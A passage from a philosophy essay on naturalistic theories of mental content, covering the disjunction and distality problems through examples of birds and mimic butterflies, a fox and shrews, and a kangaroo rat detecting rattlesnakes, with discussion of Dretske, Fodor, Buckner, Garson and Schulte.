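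For the bird, broader contents are more reliable, but avoidance is worth less when they are true. If getting sick is as bad as losing two meals, avoidance is worth 2 meals on average when "noxious monarch" is true, about 1.6 when "monarch" is true, and 1.1 when "monarch or viceroy" is true. Their reliabilities are 0.7, 0.8 and 1 respectively. Bergman sees no neutral way to decide whether reliability or value matters more, and suggests that the state has all three contents. "Noxious monarch" helps to explain why avoidance was worth learning, while "monarch or viceroy" explains which butterflies the bird avoids.

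Disagreement among philosophers is not strong evidence of indeterminacy on its own, because they disagree about many questions that have one right answer. Bergman's better point is that the rivals here do not dispute the underlying facts. They could agree about which butterflies trigger C and when avoidance helped the bird, and still disagree about which of these facts gives "the content".

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that a state with several contents can still be right or wrong, because each content sets its own standard. A state can meet some standards and fail others, so error is a matter of degree. When the bird sees a noxious monarch, C meets all three standards. It meets two for a harmless monarch and only one for a viceroy. To the objection that truth does not come in degrees, Bergman answers that a representation's correctness need not be the same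 thing as truth, but accepts that we would still need to explain how we can call particular sentences true.

Another worry is that the view allows too many contents. Bergman's minimal theory counts as content any condition that had to hold for a state to match the world as it did on past occasions of success. Taken literally, this includes "a monarch or a teapot", which is true whenever there is a monarch. Bergman excludes such contents by distinguishing natural from artificial similarities, but the theory doesn't explain this distinction. The theory also allows contents about the pattern on the animal's retina, which hardly anyone wants. Bergman leaves open whether to accept these or adopt a stricter theory.

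Bergman does not extend the view to ordinary human beliefs. If Fred believes that an insect is a monarch, he might have recognised its wings or taken an entomologist's word for it. He might then photograph the insect, count it in a survey or keep it away from his pet bird. No single sight or action fixes what his belief is about, but all these uses depend on the insect's being a monarch. Dretske's bird has only one use for its state. Bergman admits that the argument is "somewhat impressionistic". Even if it succeeds, it gives Dretske only part of what he wanted. He thought of the bird's state as a simple belief, but on Bergman's view it lacks the definite content of a belief.

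In the later paper, Bergman no longer uses vagueness to support the case for indeterminacy. With a vague word like "tall", it is unsettled whether any particular height, such as 180 cm, is the cut-off. An indeterminate state, by contrast, definitely meets the conditions for having each of several contents. Bergman concludes that vagueness and indeterminacy are probably different phenomena, and that the case for indeterminacy has to rest on the other arguments.

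The same distinction separates Stich's map from the puzzle about the three candidates. In the middle of the map, it is unsettled whether C indicates monarchs at all, much as it can be unsettled whether someone is tall. The three candidates would remain even if the bird's habitat had a sharp boundary and we knew every insect in it. One could answer Lockery and Stich by accepting that C has several contents, but we still wouldn't know where on the map C gains or loses one of them.

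### Viceroys that taste bad

In 1991 the biologists Ritland and Brower reported that viceroys are themselves distasteful to birds. The 2014 blog post *Readers wildlife photos and a biology lesson*, on Why Evolution Is True, gives the butterfly specialist Marcus Kronforst's opinion that the traditional story is wrong, or at least too simple.

If the 20 viceroys in the example are noxious too, then 90 of the 100 insects would have punished the bird. When the viceroys were harmless, "noxious monarch" and "noxious butterfly" were true on the same 70 occasions, so the figures gave no reason to choose between them. With noxious viceroys, "noxious monarch" is still true on 70 occasions but "noxious butterfly" is true on 90, so "noxious butterfly" better explains why avoidance was worth learning.

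A success-based theorist should therefore say that C represents noxious butterflies. On this view, a bird that avoids a viceroy has made no mistake, so Dretske's example is not a case of error. If C represents monarchs, the bird is still mistaken, but its mistake keeps it from eating a foul-tasting butterfly. That is another reason to doubt that its history of punishment gave C the content "monarch".

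Lockery and Stich's argument still works on a smaller scale, because it needs only some harmless insects that trigger C, and the 10 harmless monarchs are enough. "Noxious butterfly" is false of those 10, while "monarch or viceroy" is still never false. Stich's map also still works as an argument about indication, since C indicates monarchs at one end of the state and "monarch or viceroy" at the other. But avoiding a viceroy now helps the bird as much as avoiding a noxious monarch, so Stich would need a different mimic to make the birds in the middle avoid something harmless.

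## A lookalike that never appeared during learning

The bird met harmless lookalikes while it was still learning about monarchs. Suppose instead that the lookalike appears only after learning. A young fox grows up on an island where the only small, brown, furry animals are mice. An internal state, C, occurs whenever the fox sees a mouse, and after about fifty successful hunts C reliably makes it pounce. Then a shrew reaches the island. Shrews have longer, more pointed snouts than mice, but this fox has never had reason to look at snouts, so C occurs and the fox pounces.

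This may be another case of the disjunction problem. Most people would say that the fox has mistaken the shrew for a mouse, and its history seems to support this, since every animal it had caught was a mouse. But every animal it had caught was also "a mouse or a shrew", so its history seems to support that content too.

### The learning period

Dretske had an answer to this in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Information as he defined it there, like indication, requires a probability of 1 and so cannot be false. But Dretske held that a state gets its content from the information it carries during learning, and keeps that content afterwards. During learning, good conditions ensure that only the right thing triggers the state. If something else triggers it later, the state is false.

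Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, describes a child learning what a bird is. Adults show the child birds and other animals, with feedback, until something in the child's head responds consistently to birds. If the child then sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds, and the child has a false belief. Dretske compares the state to blue ink on a map, which means water even where the mapmaker has put it in the wrong place.

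Artiga (2012) describes a related proposal by Jesse Prinz, on which a concept can represent only the kind of thing that first caused it to form. This excludes shrews, since no shrew helped to form C, but it leaves "small furry animal" as a possible content, because the mice that formed C were also small furry animals.

### Fodor's objection

In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), Fodor argued that Dretske had not explained how a state could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main objection. If the shrew had arrived the day before the fox finished learning, it would have triggered C then too, because the fox was no better at telling shrews from mice that day than the day after. The fox met only mice during learning because only mice were there. We could equally say that it learned to recognise "mouse or shrew", in which case it is right about the shrew.

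Dretske cannot reply that only what actually happened matters, because he holds that a mere coincidence carries no information. In one of his examples, all the spheres in an area happen to be plastic, but a state that depends on a thing's being spherical does not thereby carry the information that it is plastic. Similarly, if all the mousy-looking animals on an island happen to be mice, a state that depends on a mousy look does not thereby carry the information that the animal is a mouse.

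Dretske could say instead that shrews were not a real possibility on the island. A fuel gauge carries information about the tank only if we ignore the chance that its spring has gone soft, and the absence of shrews might be a similar background condition. But Dretske admits that the choice of background conditions is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. He also says that seeing Jimmy come through the door does not tell you it is Jimmy if it could have been his twin, however rarely the twin comes home at that hour. So the reply works only if something like a wide sea keeps shrews away, and not if they live on the next farm. It also faces the problem of Stich's map, because no definite line marks how near a lookalike has to be to count as a real possibility.

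Dretske's treatment of another example also counts against him. Everything adults teach a child to call "water" contains oxygen atoms, so we need a reason to say the child has learned about water and not oxygen. Dretske's reason is that the child would not call rust or air "water", though both contain oxygen. That is a good reason, but if responses to untried samples show what a child has learned, then the child who says "bird" at the sight of an airplane has learned "bird or airplane".

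Appealing to the adults' intention that the child learn about birds would explain the content of the child's state by the content of someone else's, which the theory was supposed to avoid. It also would not help with the fox, which has no teacher.

### Whether learning ends

Fodor also objected that there is no principled line between learning and having learned. Children alternate between using a word correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, cites research on expertise to show that people can keep improving for decades. If the fox's learning ended on Monday and the shrew came on Tuesday, the fox made a mistake. If everything about Tuesday was the same but the learning ended on Wednesday, the fox was right, because the shrew was one of the things that fixed the content of C.

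A blurred boundary would not matter much by itself, since childhood has no exact end either. A bigger problem is that Dretske's theory makes error impossible before the boundary. The University of Houston's *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6* point out that this seems backwards, because learners usually make most of their mistakes early. The notes consider the reply that early mistakes are only failures of behaviour, not false representations. That may be right about the fox's first few pounces, but it is hard to believe about a learner that has nearly finished learning.

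We could save the theory by counting something as learning only if it produces a perfect indicator. Robert Cummins replies in the chapter *Covariance III* that there may then be no such thing as learning. Slater (1990) also concludes in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to allow for error.

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, depends on what the fox is like now and ignores how it learned. C means "mouse" because shrews trigger C only because mice do, while mice would trigger C whether or not shrews did. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. It fits the idea that the fox could learn to recognise shrews, after which mice would still trigger C and shrews would not. In the preceding chapter, *Covariance II*, Cummins objects that both animals trigger C through the same mousy look. If that look lost its effect, neither animal would trigger C. If only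 the mice came to look different, perhaps because of a disfiguring disease, shrews would still trigger it. To make the dependence run one way, we have to suppose that the look loses its effect when we break the link with mice, but that shrews come to look different to the fox when we break the link with shrews. Cummins allows that the theory could include these two rules, but doubts that it would then explain why C means "mouse".

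### Triggering, reward and revision

Fodor's objection to the learning period depends on what would have triggered C. We can also ask whether a pounce on a shrew would have brought a reward, and how the fox would have changed its responses after finding out that something was wrong. These three questions can have different answers, though philosophers often discuss them as one.

What would have triggered C depends on the fox's eyes and brain. A shrew would have triggered it, and a toy mouse or a brown leaf in the wind might have too. If what would have triggered C determines its content, then C applies to all such things and is never wrong about any of them.

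Whether a pounce would have brought a reward also depends on how shrews taste to the fox. Suppose they taste so foul that the fox spits them out. A shrew encountered during learning would then have triggered C, but pouncing on it would have brought no reward, which is a reason to exclude shrews from C's content. If the fox likes eating shrews, this reason no longer applies, and C may represent something like "small edible animal".

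When a person supplies the reward, the answer depends on that person. Suppose two children have had exactly the same lessons about mice. One child's parent is a zoologist who would have corrected the child for calling a shrew a mouse, while the other's parent would have said "well done". It would be strange if the children's states had different contents because of how their parents would have responded to something that never happened.

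How the fox would revise its responses depends on how it learns. We can use the Rescorla–Wagner rule again, replacing red and the triangle with two new features. Mice and shrews both have the mousy look, but only mice have a blunt snout. With learning rates of 0.3 for the look and 0.1 for the snout, training on mice alone gives the look a strength of 0.75 and the snout 0.25. A shrew has only the look, so the fox expects food with a strength of 0.75, and we can assume this is enough to make it pounce.

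If the shrew is inedible, the error is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and the look's strength falls by 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 to 0.525. As the fox keeps catching both animals, the strengths settle only when the prediction of food is 1 for mice and 0 for shrews. That requires a strength of 0 for the look and 1 for the snout, so the fox ends up hunting mice and ignoring shrews.

If the shrew is good to eat, it is better than the fox expected. The error is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the look gains strength. The strengths now settle at 1 for the look and 0 for the snout, and the fox treats the two animals alike.

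The fox might also be unable to tell the snouts apart, which leaves it only the look to go by. The strength of the look then drifts towards the proportion of mousy-looking animals that are edible. If nine in ten are mice and the rest are foul shrews, the strength hovers around 0.9, and the fox keeps pouncing on shrews for the rest of its life.

| What shrews are like | Would a shrew have triggered C? | Would it have brought a reward? | Would the fox go on treating shrews like mice? |
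|---|---|---|---|
| Foul, and the fox can learn to see the difference | Yes | No | No |
| Foul, and the fox can never see the difference | Yes | No | Yes |
| Good to eat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" is a reason to include shrews in the content, and a "no" is a reason to leave them out. The columns agree only in the last row.

The table also shows a gap in Fodor's objection. He is right that a shrew would have triggered C during learning. But if foul shrews had been on the island throughout, a fox that could see snouts would have learned to use them and would not have ended up with the same state. The objection works best for a shrew that arrives at the last moment, when it can still trigger C but the fox has no time to learn from the result. The objection refutes the claim that a period of accuracy fixes the content, but it leaves open whether something else about learning could.

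### Buckner's forward-looking theory

Buckner bases content on how a learner would revise its responses. On this theory, a state represents the property that learning would make it track better, in the learner's environment, if learning changed it at all. The learning must work properly and make this outcome systematically likely. A state's content can therefore go beyond what the learner can currently tell apart, but only as far as the learner could correct itself. Content depends on the direction of learning, so the theory does not require learning to end. It also implies that two foxes with the same history with mice could have states with different contents if only one of them could learn to use snouts as a cue.

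The learner must detect its own errors, because a teacher who marked responses right or wrong would already have to know what the state represented. Buckner's main example of a suitable mechanism is Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus. This network passes sensory input through a middle layer with fewer units and predicts the next input. It then compares the prediction with the actual input and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference.

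The network's middle layer has to separate patterns that lead to different outcomes in order to predict well, and merge patterns that lead to the same outcome because it has few units to spare. Buckner illustrates the need to separate patterns with William James, who could hardly tell claret from Burgundy until he had practised. Over time, the network's groupings settle on clusters of features that reliably occur together in the world, and for a simple animal these usually correspond to natural kinds. Once a grouping is near enough to one of these clusters, further learning will very probably bring it nearer. For Buckner, the state represents that cluster, even if the learner's grouping never fully matches it.

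Suppose the fox learns in this way. When C occurs, the fox expects a certain smell, squeak and taste, and the shrew supplies the wrong ones. The fox needs to know only that its expectations have failed, not that the animal is a shrew. Changes that lead to fewer failures tend to last. If those changes would eventually make C respond only to mice, then C already represented mice when the fox pounced on its first shrew. This could be true even if shrews were good to eat, because the fox is now predicting more than food. Revision and reward would then lead to opposite answers in the last row of the table.

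When Buckner's daughter was three, she saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so we cannot appeal to an earlier period when she got it right. But if we say she had no representation of cats, it is hard to explain why she made that mistake and not some other. Buckner says she represented the tiger as a cat, because she would predictably learn to tell the two apart. Frogs that never learn to stop snapping at pellets have no contents of this kind, though Buckner allows that they may have simpler ones.

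The theory can look circular, since an error is a failure to match a state's content and the content depends on how the learner responds to errors. Buckner replies that the learner never compares a state with its content. Someone who takes a decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, and notices when they are missing. For the same reason, nothing in the future has to affect the present. This seems to answer the charge of circularity, but the learner has to detect quacking and feathers through simpler states, and Buckner assumes that evolution and conditioning have already given those states their contents. The theory therefore does not settle whether one of them represents quacking or a pattern of vibration in the ear.

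### Whether ravens represent seeing

Buckner applies the theory to a long dispute about chimpanzees. In an experiment that Hare and colleagues published in 2000, low-ranking chimpanzees each competed for food with a dominant one. Some of the food was in the open and some was behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant animal. The low-ranking chimpanzees were more likely to take the hidden food. Some researchers conclude that chimpanzees represent what others can see. Sceptics reply that chimpanzees may represent only the line of gaze, which runs from another animal's eyes to the nearest opaque object. Both sides accept the results, and dozens of later experiments on several species have not settled the dispute.

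Buckner argues that an animal that represents seeing should be able to connect it with new signs that have nothing to do with gaze. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner tested this in 2016 with ravens, which hide food differently when another raven is watching. The researchers first taught each raven to look through a peephole at an experimenter hiding food, which the raven could then steal. Later, each raven hid its own food in three conditions: with another raven visible through an open window, with the window covered, and with the window covered but a peephole open while a loudspeaker played the sounds of a raven next door. With the peephole open, the ravens behaved as they did when they could see a watcher, even though there was no gaze to follow.

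Buckner concludes that the ravens represented seeing even before they knew about peepholes. The experiment is good evidence that the ravens were not relying only on visible gaze, but weaker evidence about what they represented earlier. Nobody showed the ravens that they had made a mistake about watchers and then recorded how they corrected it. The ravens came to treat two situations alike, and someone who ties content to the past could say that the peephole training gave them a new content. We can infer the earlier content from the later ability only if we already accept the forward-looking theory. Buckner notes that some sceptics remain unconvinced, although a similar experiment with chimpanzees had a similar result.

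### Learning the wrong lesson

Learners are disposed to learn false things as well as true ones. Suppose that shrews make the fox violently sick, so that λ is −1 for shrews, and assume that the fox pounces only when its expectation is above 0.5. The first shrew produces an error of −1 − 0.75 = −1.75, so the look's associative strength falls by 0.525 to 0.225. The next mouse has the look and the blunt snout, which together give 0.225 + 0.25 = 0.475. This is below the threshold, so the fox lets the mouse go. It now avoids mice as well as shrews, and because it never pounces, it never finds out that mice are still good to eat.

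Buckner accepts that a revision can be mistaken, but expects mistaken revisions to cause further errors until the learner corrects them. In this case the fox makes no further errors about food. Buckner could reply that the fox still sees, hears and smells mice, so it can keep sorting them from shrews even if it eats neither. That is plausible, but it makes the content depend more on the fox's curiosity than on any reward it received.

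Buckner could also say that the fox's learning has not worked properly. This reply needs an account of proper learning. If proper learning is the kind that evolution favoured, extreme caution about poison may well qualify, and the content again depends partly on the past. If it is learning that leads a state to track what it represents, the account is circular.

### Who chooses the test

What the fox learns also depends on which animals it meets. If an experimenter releases foul-tasting shrews, the fox learns to pounce only on mice. If the experimenter releases foul-tasting brown mice among edible grey ones, it learns to pounce only on grey mice. If the experimenter releases edible voles, it learns to pounce on voles as well. The natural description, that the shrews expose a mistake while the brown mice and the voles teach the fox something new, already assumes that C means "mouse".

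This is an example of a wider problem. Boghossian notes in *Naturalizing Content* that many theorists look for a situation in which only the thing represented could trigger a state. They have to describe that situation without mentioning what the state represents. Cummins doubts that anyone can do this for ideal conditions, because ideal conditions have to exclude every source of error.

Buckner's definition doesn't leave the choice to an experimenter, because the learner's actual environment determines which revisions are likely. But before the boat landed, there were no shrews in the fox's environment, and no likely revision would have separated mice from shrews. If C represented "mouse or shrew" at that point and "mouse" once shrews arrived, its content changed before the fox had seen a shrew. Buckner could reply that C represented mice from the start, because the features of mice form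 a natural cluster and those of "mouse or shrew" do not. This is a reasonable answer to the disjunction, but it does less to separate "mouse" from "rodent", since the same cluster of features marks both on the island.

### Mistakes that nobody could discover

The disagreement is clearest for a fox that can never see the difference between the animals. Buckner does not attribute to a state any content that the animal could not learn to track, even with plenty of evidence of error. On this view, if a fox would keep pouncing on foul shrews forever, its state has no content that excludes them. Buckner's reason is practical. Researchers can test a claim about content by showing an animal its mistakes and watching whether it improves, but this test would not work if the content went beyond anything the animal could learn.

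This is a reasonable rule for designing experiments, but it is less convincing as an account of what error is. Cummins points out that experts may understand the difference between two things and still do no better than chance at telling them apart, as doctors sometimes do when diagnosing diseases. A doctor who gives the wrong diagnosis is wrong even if no test could have revealed the mistake. Buckner suggests that language and shared knowledge may support a further kind of content, which could account for the doctor's error, but the fox has neither. A success-based theorist can still say that the fox makes a mistake every time it bites into a foul shrew, because no such pounce could have fed it, whereas on Buckner's theory it makes a mistake only if it could learn to do better.

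## The snake, and the sights and sounds that signal it

Those who disagreed about the fox all assumed that its state represents some kind of animal. But the fox detects animals by sight, and a mousy pattern on its retina came before every successful pounce, so the state might represent only the pattern. Dretske took up this distality problem in his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*. His 1981 book had used the learning period to keep the wrong things from causing a state, but in the 1986 paper learning matters because it gives an animal new ways of detecting the same thing.

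### A bacterium with a compass

Dretske begins with certain marine bacteria that have only one way of detecting what they need. These bacteria die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down to the north, so bacteria that swim along it reach the sediment at the bottom, where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above the water, the bacteria follow it up to the surface and die.

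Slater points out that the position of the bacteria's magnetosomes normally indicates several things, including the direction of the magnetic field right beside the bacterium, the direction of the earth's field in that region, which way is up, and where the oxygen is. With the bar magnet overhead, their position still correctly indicated the field beside the bacterium, but not most of the others. So the magnetosomes misrepresented where the safe water was only if that is what they represented in the first place.

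Slater thinks that evolution gives us a reason to set that nearby field aside. There is no reason to think magnetosomes would have evolved if the field's direction had not correlated with the direction of safe water. Dretske had considered a similar argument about fruit flies, which have a light sensor that helps them reach humid places, because dark places tend to be humid. He agreed that the sensor has the function of getting the fly to humid places, but replied that it does so by indicating brightness, and that nothing in the fly has to indicate humidity. Likewise, the bacterium avoids oxygen using a sensor for magnetic direction.

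The safe water, like switch B in Stich's box, is on a side branch off the causal chain that leads to the magnetosomes' position. But the earth's field and the field beside the bacterium are both links in that chain, and the magnets helped the bacteria only when both fields pointed the right way. Dretske concluded that such a creature has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

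### Two senses and a new smell

In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson illustrates the rest of Dretske's argument with a kangaroo rat, a small desert rodent that rattlesnakes hunt. The rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight, which makes a pattern on its retina, or by the sound of the rattle, which makes one in its ear. Either pattern is enough to produce an internal state, C. Let us suppose C makes the rat leap away.

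To see how a second sense helps, suppose that C occurs 100 times in one month, with a snake present each time. The rat sees the snake on 70 of these occasions, hears it on 50, and does both on 20. Early in the next month, the rat learns to recognise the snake's smell, and C occurs 100 more times.

| Proposed content of C | Times true in the first month | Times true in the second month |
|---|---|---|
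| The sight of a snake | 70 | 50 |
| The sound of a rattle | 50 | 40 |
| The sight or the sound | 100 | 75 |
| The sight, the sound or the smell | 100 | 100 |
| A snake | 100 | 100 |

In the first month, the rat heard the snake without seeing it on 30 occasions and saw it without hearing it on 50, so C cannot represent either the sight or the sound. By Dretske's strict standard, C indicated the snake without indicating either signal. Garson argues that C is no more about the sight than about the sound, so the snake itself seems to be the only choice that isn't arbitrary.

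Dretske saw that C might instead represent "this sight or that sound", which was also true on all 100 occasions. In that case, the rat would be right even when it leapt away from a recording of a rattle, because the sound did reach its ear. Adding a second sense therefore adds an alternative to the proximal content but does not rule that content out.

Dretske's answer depends on learning. The rat often smells a snake while looking at one, and after enough of these meetings the smell alone produces C. On 25 occasions in the second month, the rat neither saw nor heard the snake, so C no longer indicates "the sight or the sound". Even a list that included the smell could be incomplete by next month, because the rat may learn to recognise the tracks a snake leaves in the sand. Dretske argues that for an animal that can go on learning new signs, there is no fixed list of signals for C to represent.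 The only thing C indicates throughout is the snake, which he calls its "time-invariant" meaning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this answer seems to rule out misrepresentation in innate perceptual systems, which do not depend on learning. By 1988 Dretske appears to have stopped requiring learning for every definite content, though he still required it for content that explains behaviour. The objection matters little for a theory that concerns only learned states, provided that the answer works for those.

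### Whether there is a list after all

The fourth row of the table is a problem for Dretske. "The sight, the sound or the smell" was true on all 200 occasions, including those before the rat had learned anything about the smell. If the rat then learns about tracks, a list that includes tracks will also have been true on every occasion so far. The rat will learn a finite number of signs before it dies, and the complete list will have been true every time one of them caused C. Barry Loewer was among those questioning Dretske's solution as early as 1987.

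Dretske can reply that the rat could always have learned one more sign. But it is not obvious why this should matter, or why C's content must stay the same. Perhaps C represented "the sight or the sound" in the first month and a longer disjunction in the second. Anyone who thinks that learning can give a state a new content has to take this possibility seriously.

Slater argues that "time-invariant" can mean two things and that neither gives Dretske what he needs. A kangaroo rat might have met snakes only behind thick glass, where it could see them but not hear or smell them. If a time-invariant meaning must be one that could not change, then this rat's C cannot represent the sight of a snake, because the rat could have learned other signs. But Slater doubts that an ability the rat never used can prevent C from having the function of indicating the only signal that has ever produced it. Similarly,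 Dretske's doorbell indicates a visitor because of who actually rings doorbells nearby, not because of who might.

If a meaning counts as time-invariant until it actually changes, then the ability to learn new signs is not enough to make C represent snakes. C would represent snakes in a rat that had learned new signs, but perhaps only a visual pattern in the rat behind glass. A defender could accept this, since on a historical theory two animals with different histories may well have states with different contents. It would still be strange if learning a smell first made the rat's visual detection of a snake about the snake.

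Slater also objects that Dretske's argument needs what she calls a Perfect Learner, an animal for which every new trigger for C is a genuine sign of a snake. Real animals learn false signs too. They avoid harmless foods that they happened to eat before falling ill, and they keep avoiding things long after the danger has gone. Suppose that our rat meets several snakes under sage bushes and starts leaping away from the smell of sage. In the third month, sage alone triggers 20 of the 100 occurrences of C, with no snake present. "A snake" is now true only 80 times, while the list with sage added is true all 100 times. If the correct content has to be true on every occasion, the list qualifies and "a snake" does not.

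Even if learning reflects what went together in the rat's experience, that doesn't settle what the rat's states represent. If "experience" means experience as the rat represented it, we need to know what the rat's states represent before we can use its learning to explain their content. If it means only what reached the rat's senses, this doesn't rule out sage, because the smell of sage occurred with the sight of snakes.

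Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) criticises the search for definite functions. He imagined a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Its owner moves it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight also works it. Accepting that coin would have been a mistake in the United States, but in Panama it is what the owner wants, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that the meaning of an animal's internal state likewise depends on the best interpretation of what the state is for, and that when two interpretations are equally good, no further fact decides between them. But his view favours the snake over the list of sights and smells, because "a snake" is a much better description of what C is for.

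### Garson's repair

Garson thinks Dretske should not have relied on content that stays the same over time, because this suggests that C also has a second content, which changes. In Garson's version, C never represents a list of stimuli, even in one rat at one moment. Function determines content, and the relevant functions belong to mechanisms that the whole species shares. No shared mechanism has the function of producing C in response to this sight, that sound and that smell, because another rat may learn a different set of signs. The species does share a mechanism for producing C in response to whatever stimuli the rat's association mechanism has linked to C.

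This is a good answer to the objection that the list is finite. A locksmith opens a finite number of locks in a lifetime, but a list of those locks would not describe the job.

The description "a stimulus that the association mechanism has recruited" avoids a list, but it still describes something at the rat's senses, not the snake. It was true whenever a learned sign produced C, and it is also true of sage, which the mechanism did happen to recruit. To count the leap away from the sage bush as a mistake, we have to say that the mechanism has the function of recruiting signs of snakes in particular.

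That could be true of a mechanism that evolved specifically to deal with snakes. But if the rat also uses it to learn about seeds, mates and shelter, Shea's point about general-purpose learning mechanisms applies, and something in the rat's own history must connect C with snakes. The most natural suggestion is that leaping away at the smell helped the rat because there was a snake nearby. This explains why C represents a snake, but it is the success-based explanation that Millikan's followers already give. It works equally well for an animal with only one sense, such as sight, because the 
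danger still comes from the snake rather than from the pattern on the retina.

Open-ended learning is therefore most useful to philosophers who reject success-based content and tie a state's content to what produces the state. Garson recommends it to them, and specifically to followers of Neander.

### Neander's rule and the red insect

Neander needs a solution because she accepts that an animal's visual system has more than one function. A toad's visual system evolved to respond to worms by responding to patterns of light, so it has the function of responding to both. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Neander chooses between them by an asymmetry in the information they carry. The pattern on the toad's retina carries information about the worm, but not the other way round. On her rule, when the information goes only one way, the content is the candidate it is about. The content is therefore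 the worm for the toad and, by the same reasoning, the snake for the kangaroo rat, and neither result depends on learning or a second sense.

In 2018 Peter Schulte imagined an insect to show that Neander's rule lets perceptual states represent hidden features. The insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, and they have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. The redness carries information about the potassium inside, so by the rule the toad's state represents something rich in potassium. But Neander holds that such states represent only visible surface features, so she would have to change the rule or give up that claim.

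A similar difficulty arises for Dretske. A sign of a snake is also a sign of whatever the snake itself indicates. Every rattlesnake had a mother, for example, so the sight, the sound and the smell all indicate that some mother snake once gave birth. Learning another sign would not help, because the new sign would indicate this too. Open-ended learning shows that C is not about anything as close as the retina, but it doesn't settle which more distant thing C is about.

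### Perceptual constancy

Schulte's own solution relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perception stable while sensory input changes. An elongated object one centimetre high takes up 2 degrees of a toad's visual field from about 29 centimetres away, and 32 degrees from a little under 2 centimetres. The toad's prey-detecting cells normally respond in both cases. Schulte concludes that the cells represent the object, since it is present every time, unlike any single retinal pattern.

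Here too, the cells might represent a list of alternatives, "this retinal pattern or that one or the next". Schulte rules this out by adding that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive one, and that if several are equally natural, it represents the most immediate. "Red" and "rich in potassium" are equally natural, but the redness comes later in the causal chain, so the toad's state represents a red speck.

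Garson has three objections. The first is that constancy is a special case of what Dretske already described, in which many different inputs lead to one state. Dretske's version covers a state that both the eye and the ear can produce, while the usual examples of constancy involve a single sense. Schulte's argument for constancy would support Dretske's broader version just as well, so Garson thinks the restriction needs a separate reason. One possible reason is that Schulte is explaining only perception, not all representation. Garson replies that we should still prefer the more general theory if it explains perception equally well.

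Garson's second objection is that the preference for natural causes is ad hoc. It gives the right answer, but nothing else in Schulte's theory leads us to expect it. Dretske adds no principle and only observes that some animals can learn new signs. This comparison is a little generous to Dretske, because his account also has to exclude the content "a stimulus that the association mechanism has recruited", and a preference for natural contents would be one way to do that.

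Dan Lloyd also uses such a preference, but without appealing to learning. His imaginary device, Squint, moves forward only when two light detectors fire together. A single light where their fields of view overlap would set it off, but so would two separate lights, one in front of each detector. Lloyd says that Squint represents the single light, partly because he allows only natural events as contents and counts the two lights as an artificial combination. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, objects that if this means only natural kinds can be represented, it would exclude cars and skyscrapers for no apparent reason. On that reading, it would also exclude traffic lights and yellow buckets as contents of learned states. Schulte's requirement is milder, since the content need only be the least disjunctive of a state's normal causes.

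A deeper problem is that constancy mechanisms may themselves depend on something constant in the input. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* describes a simple visual system that treats the brightest region in view as white. Suppose it sees a white surface, which reflects all the light that reaches it, beside a grey one that reflects half. In even lighting, the light from the white surface is always twice as strong as the light from the grey one, however bright the day is. The system's "white" state therefore correlates with a white surface, but also with "the brightest region of the incoming light", which is a feature of the proximal input.

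In uneven lighting, the brightest region may not be a white surface. If the white surface receives 3 units of light and the grey one receives 9, they send back 3 and 4.5 units, so the system treats the grey surface as white. This is an illusion if the state represents white surfaces, but not if it represents the brightest region. A preference for natural causes does not clearly settle which one it represents. Being the brightest is a relation between regions of light, but a surface's colour also depends on relations, such as the gaps between the energy levels its electrons can occupy. Balthazar doubts that either is more natural than the other.

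This argument is less of a threat to Dretske's version. A relation between brighter and darker regions might explain how an animal sees white in different lights, but it could not also be present in a sound and a smell. Using several senses helps because their inputs have so little in common.

Balthazar also notes that a constancy mechanism does not help if the animal's ancestors never used it. If the lighting had always been the same, one proximal pattern would have been present on every occasion that mattered. Slater has a similar doubt about an unused ability to learn. In both cases, the animal could have coped with other signals, but only one occurred in its history.

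Garson's third objection is that the red insect does not raise a distality problem. Everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect, and the only question is whether it represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium. That is fair to this example, but the question of how distal a state's content is does not always concern a single object. In Stich's box, for example, switch A and the light are different objects, so a theory still needs a reason to stop at the light.

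### Schulte's reply

Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that Garson's criticisms miss their mark and that the Dretskean alternative faces two problems of its own, an empirical one and one about changing response functions. (A response function is the function of producing a state in response to something.)

Dretske's argument depends heavily on what animals can actually learn. A rat might be able to add a smell to a sight and a sound without every perceptual state that represents a distal thing being open to new triggers of any kind. Even animals that can learn new signs have limits. The rats that fell ill after drinking dyed water, for example, ignored its colour. If biology allows only certain stimuli to become triggers for C, then all the stimuli that could become triggers form a fixed list. Dretske's argument requires that no such list exist, even one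 too long for anyone to write down.

The possibility that functions change is especially awkward for Garson, who has argued, together with Papineau, that a connection in the brain acquires a function when it outlasts competing connections because of its effects. The connection between the smell and C fits this description, so once it has proved useful, it seems to have the function of producing C in response to the smell. This rat would then have a function for each sign it has learned, in addition to any it shares with its species, and the list of these functions would be finite but would grow as the rat learns.

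Garson can reply that the new connection lasted because it helped the rat escape from snakes, so its function also involves the snake. This is better than saying that only the shared function fixes the content, which would give up the idea that learning can provide content that evolution has not. The defence again succeeds by appealing to what made the leap useful, and depends little on the number of signs the rat could learn.

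### Snakes and other dangerous things

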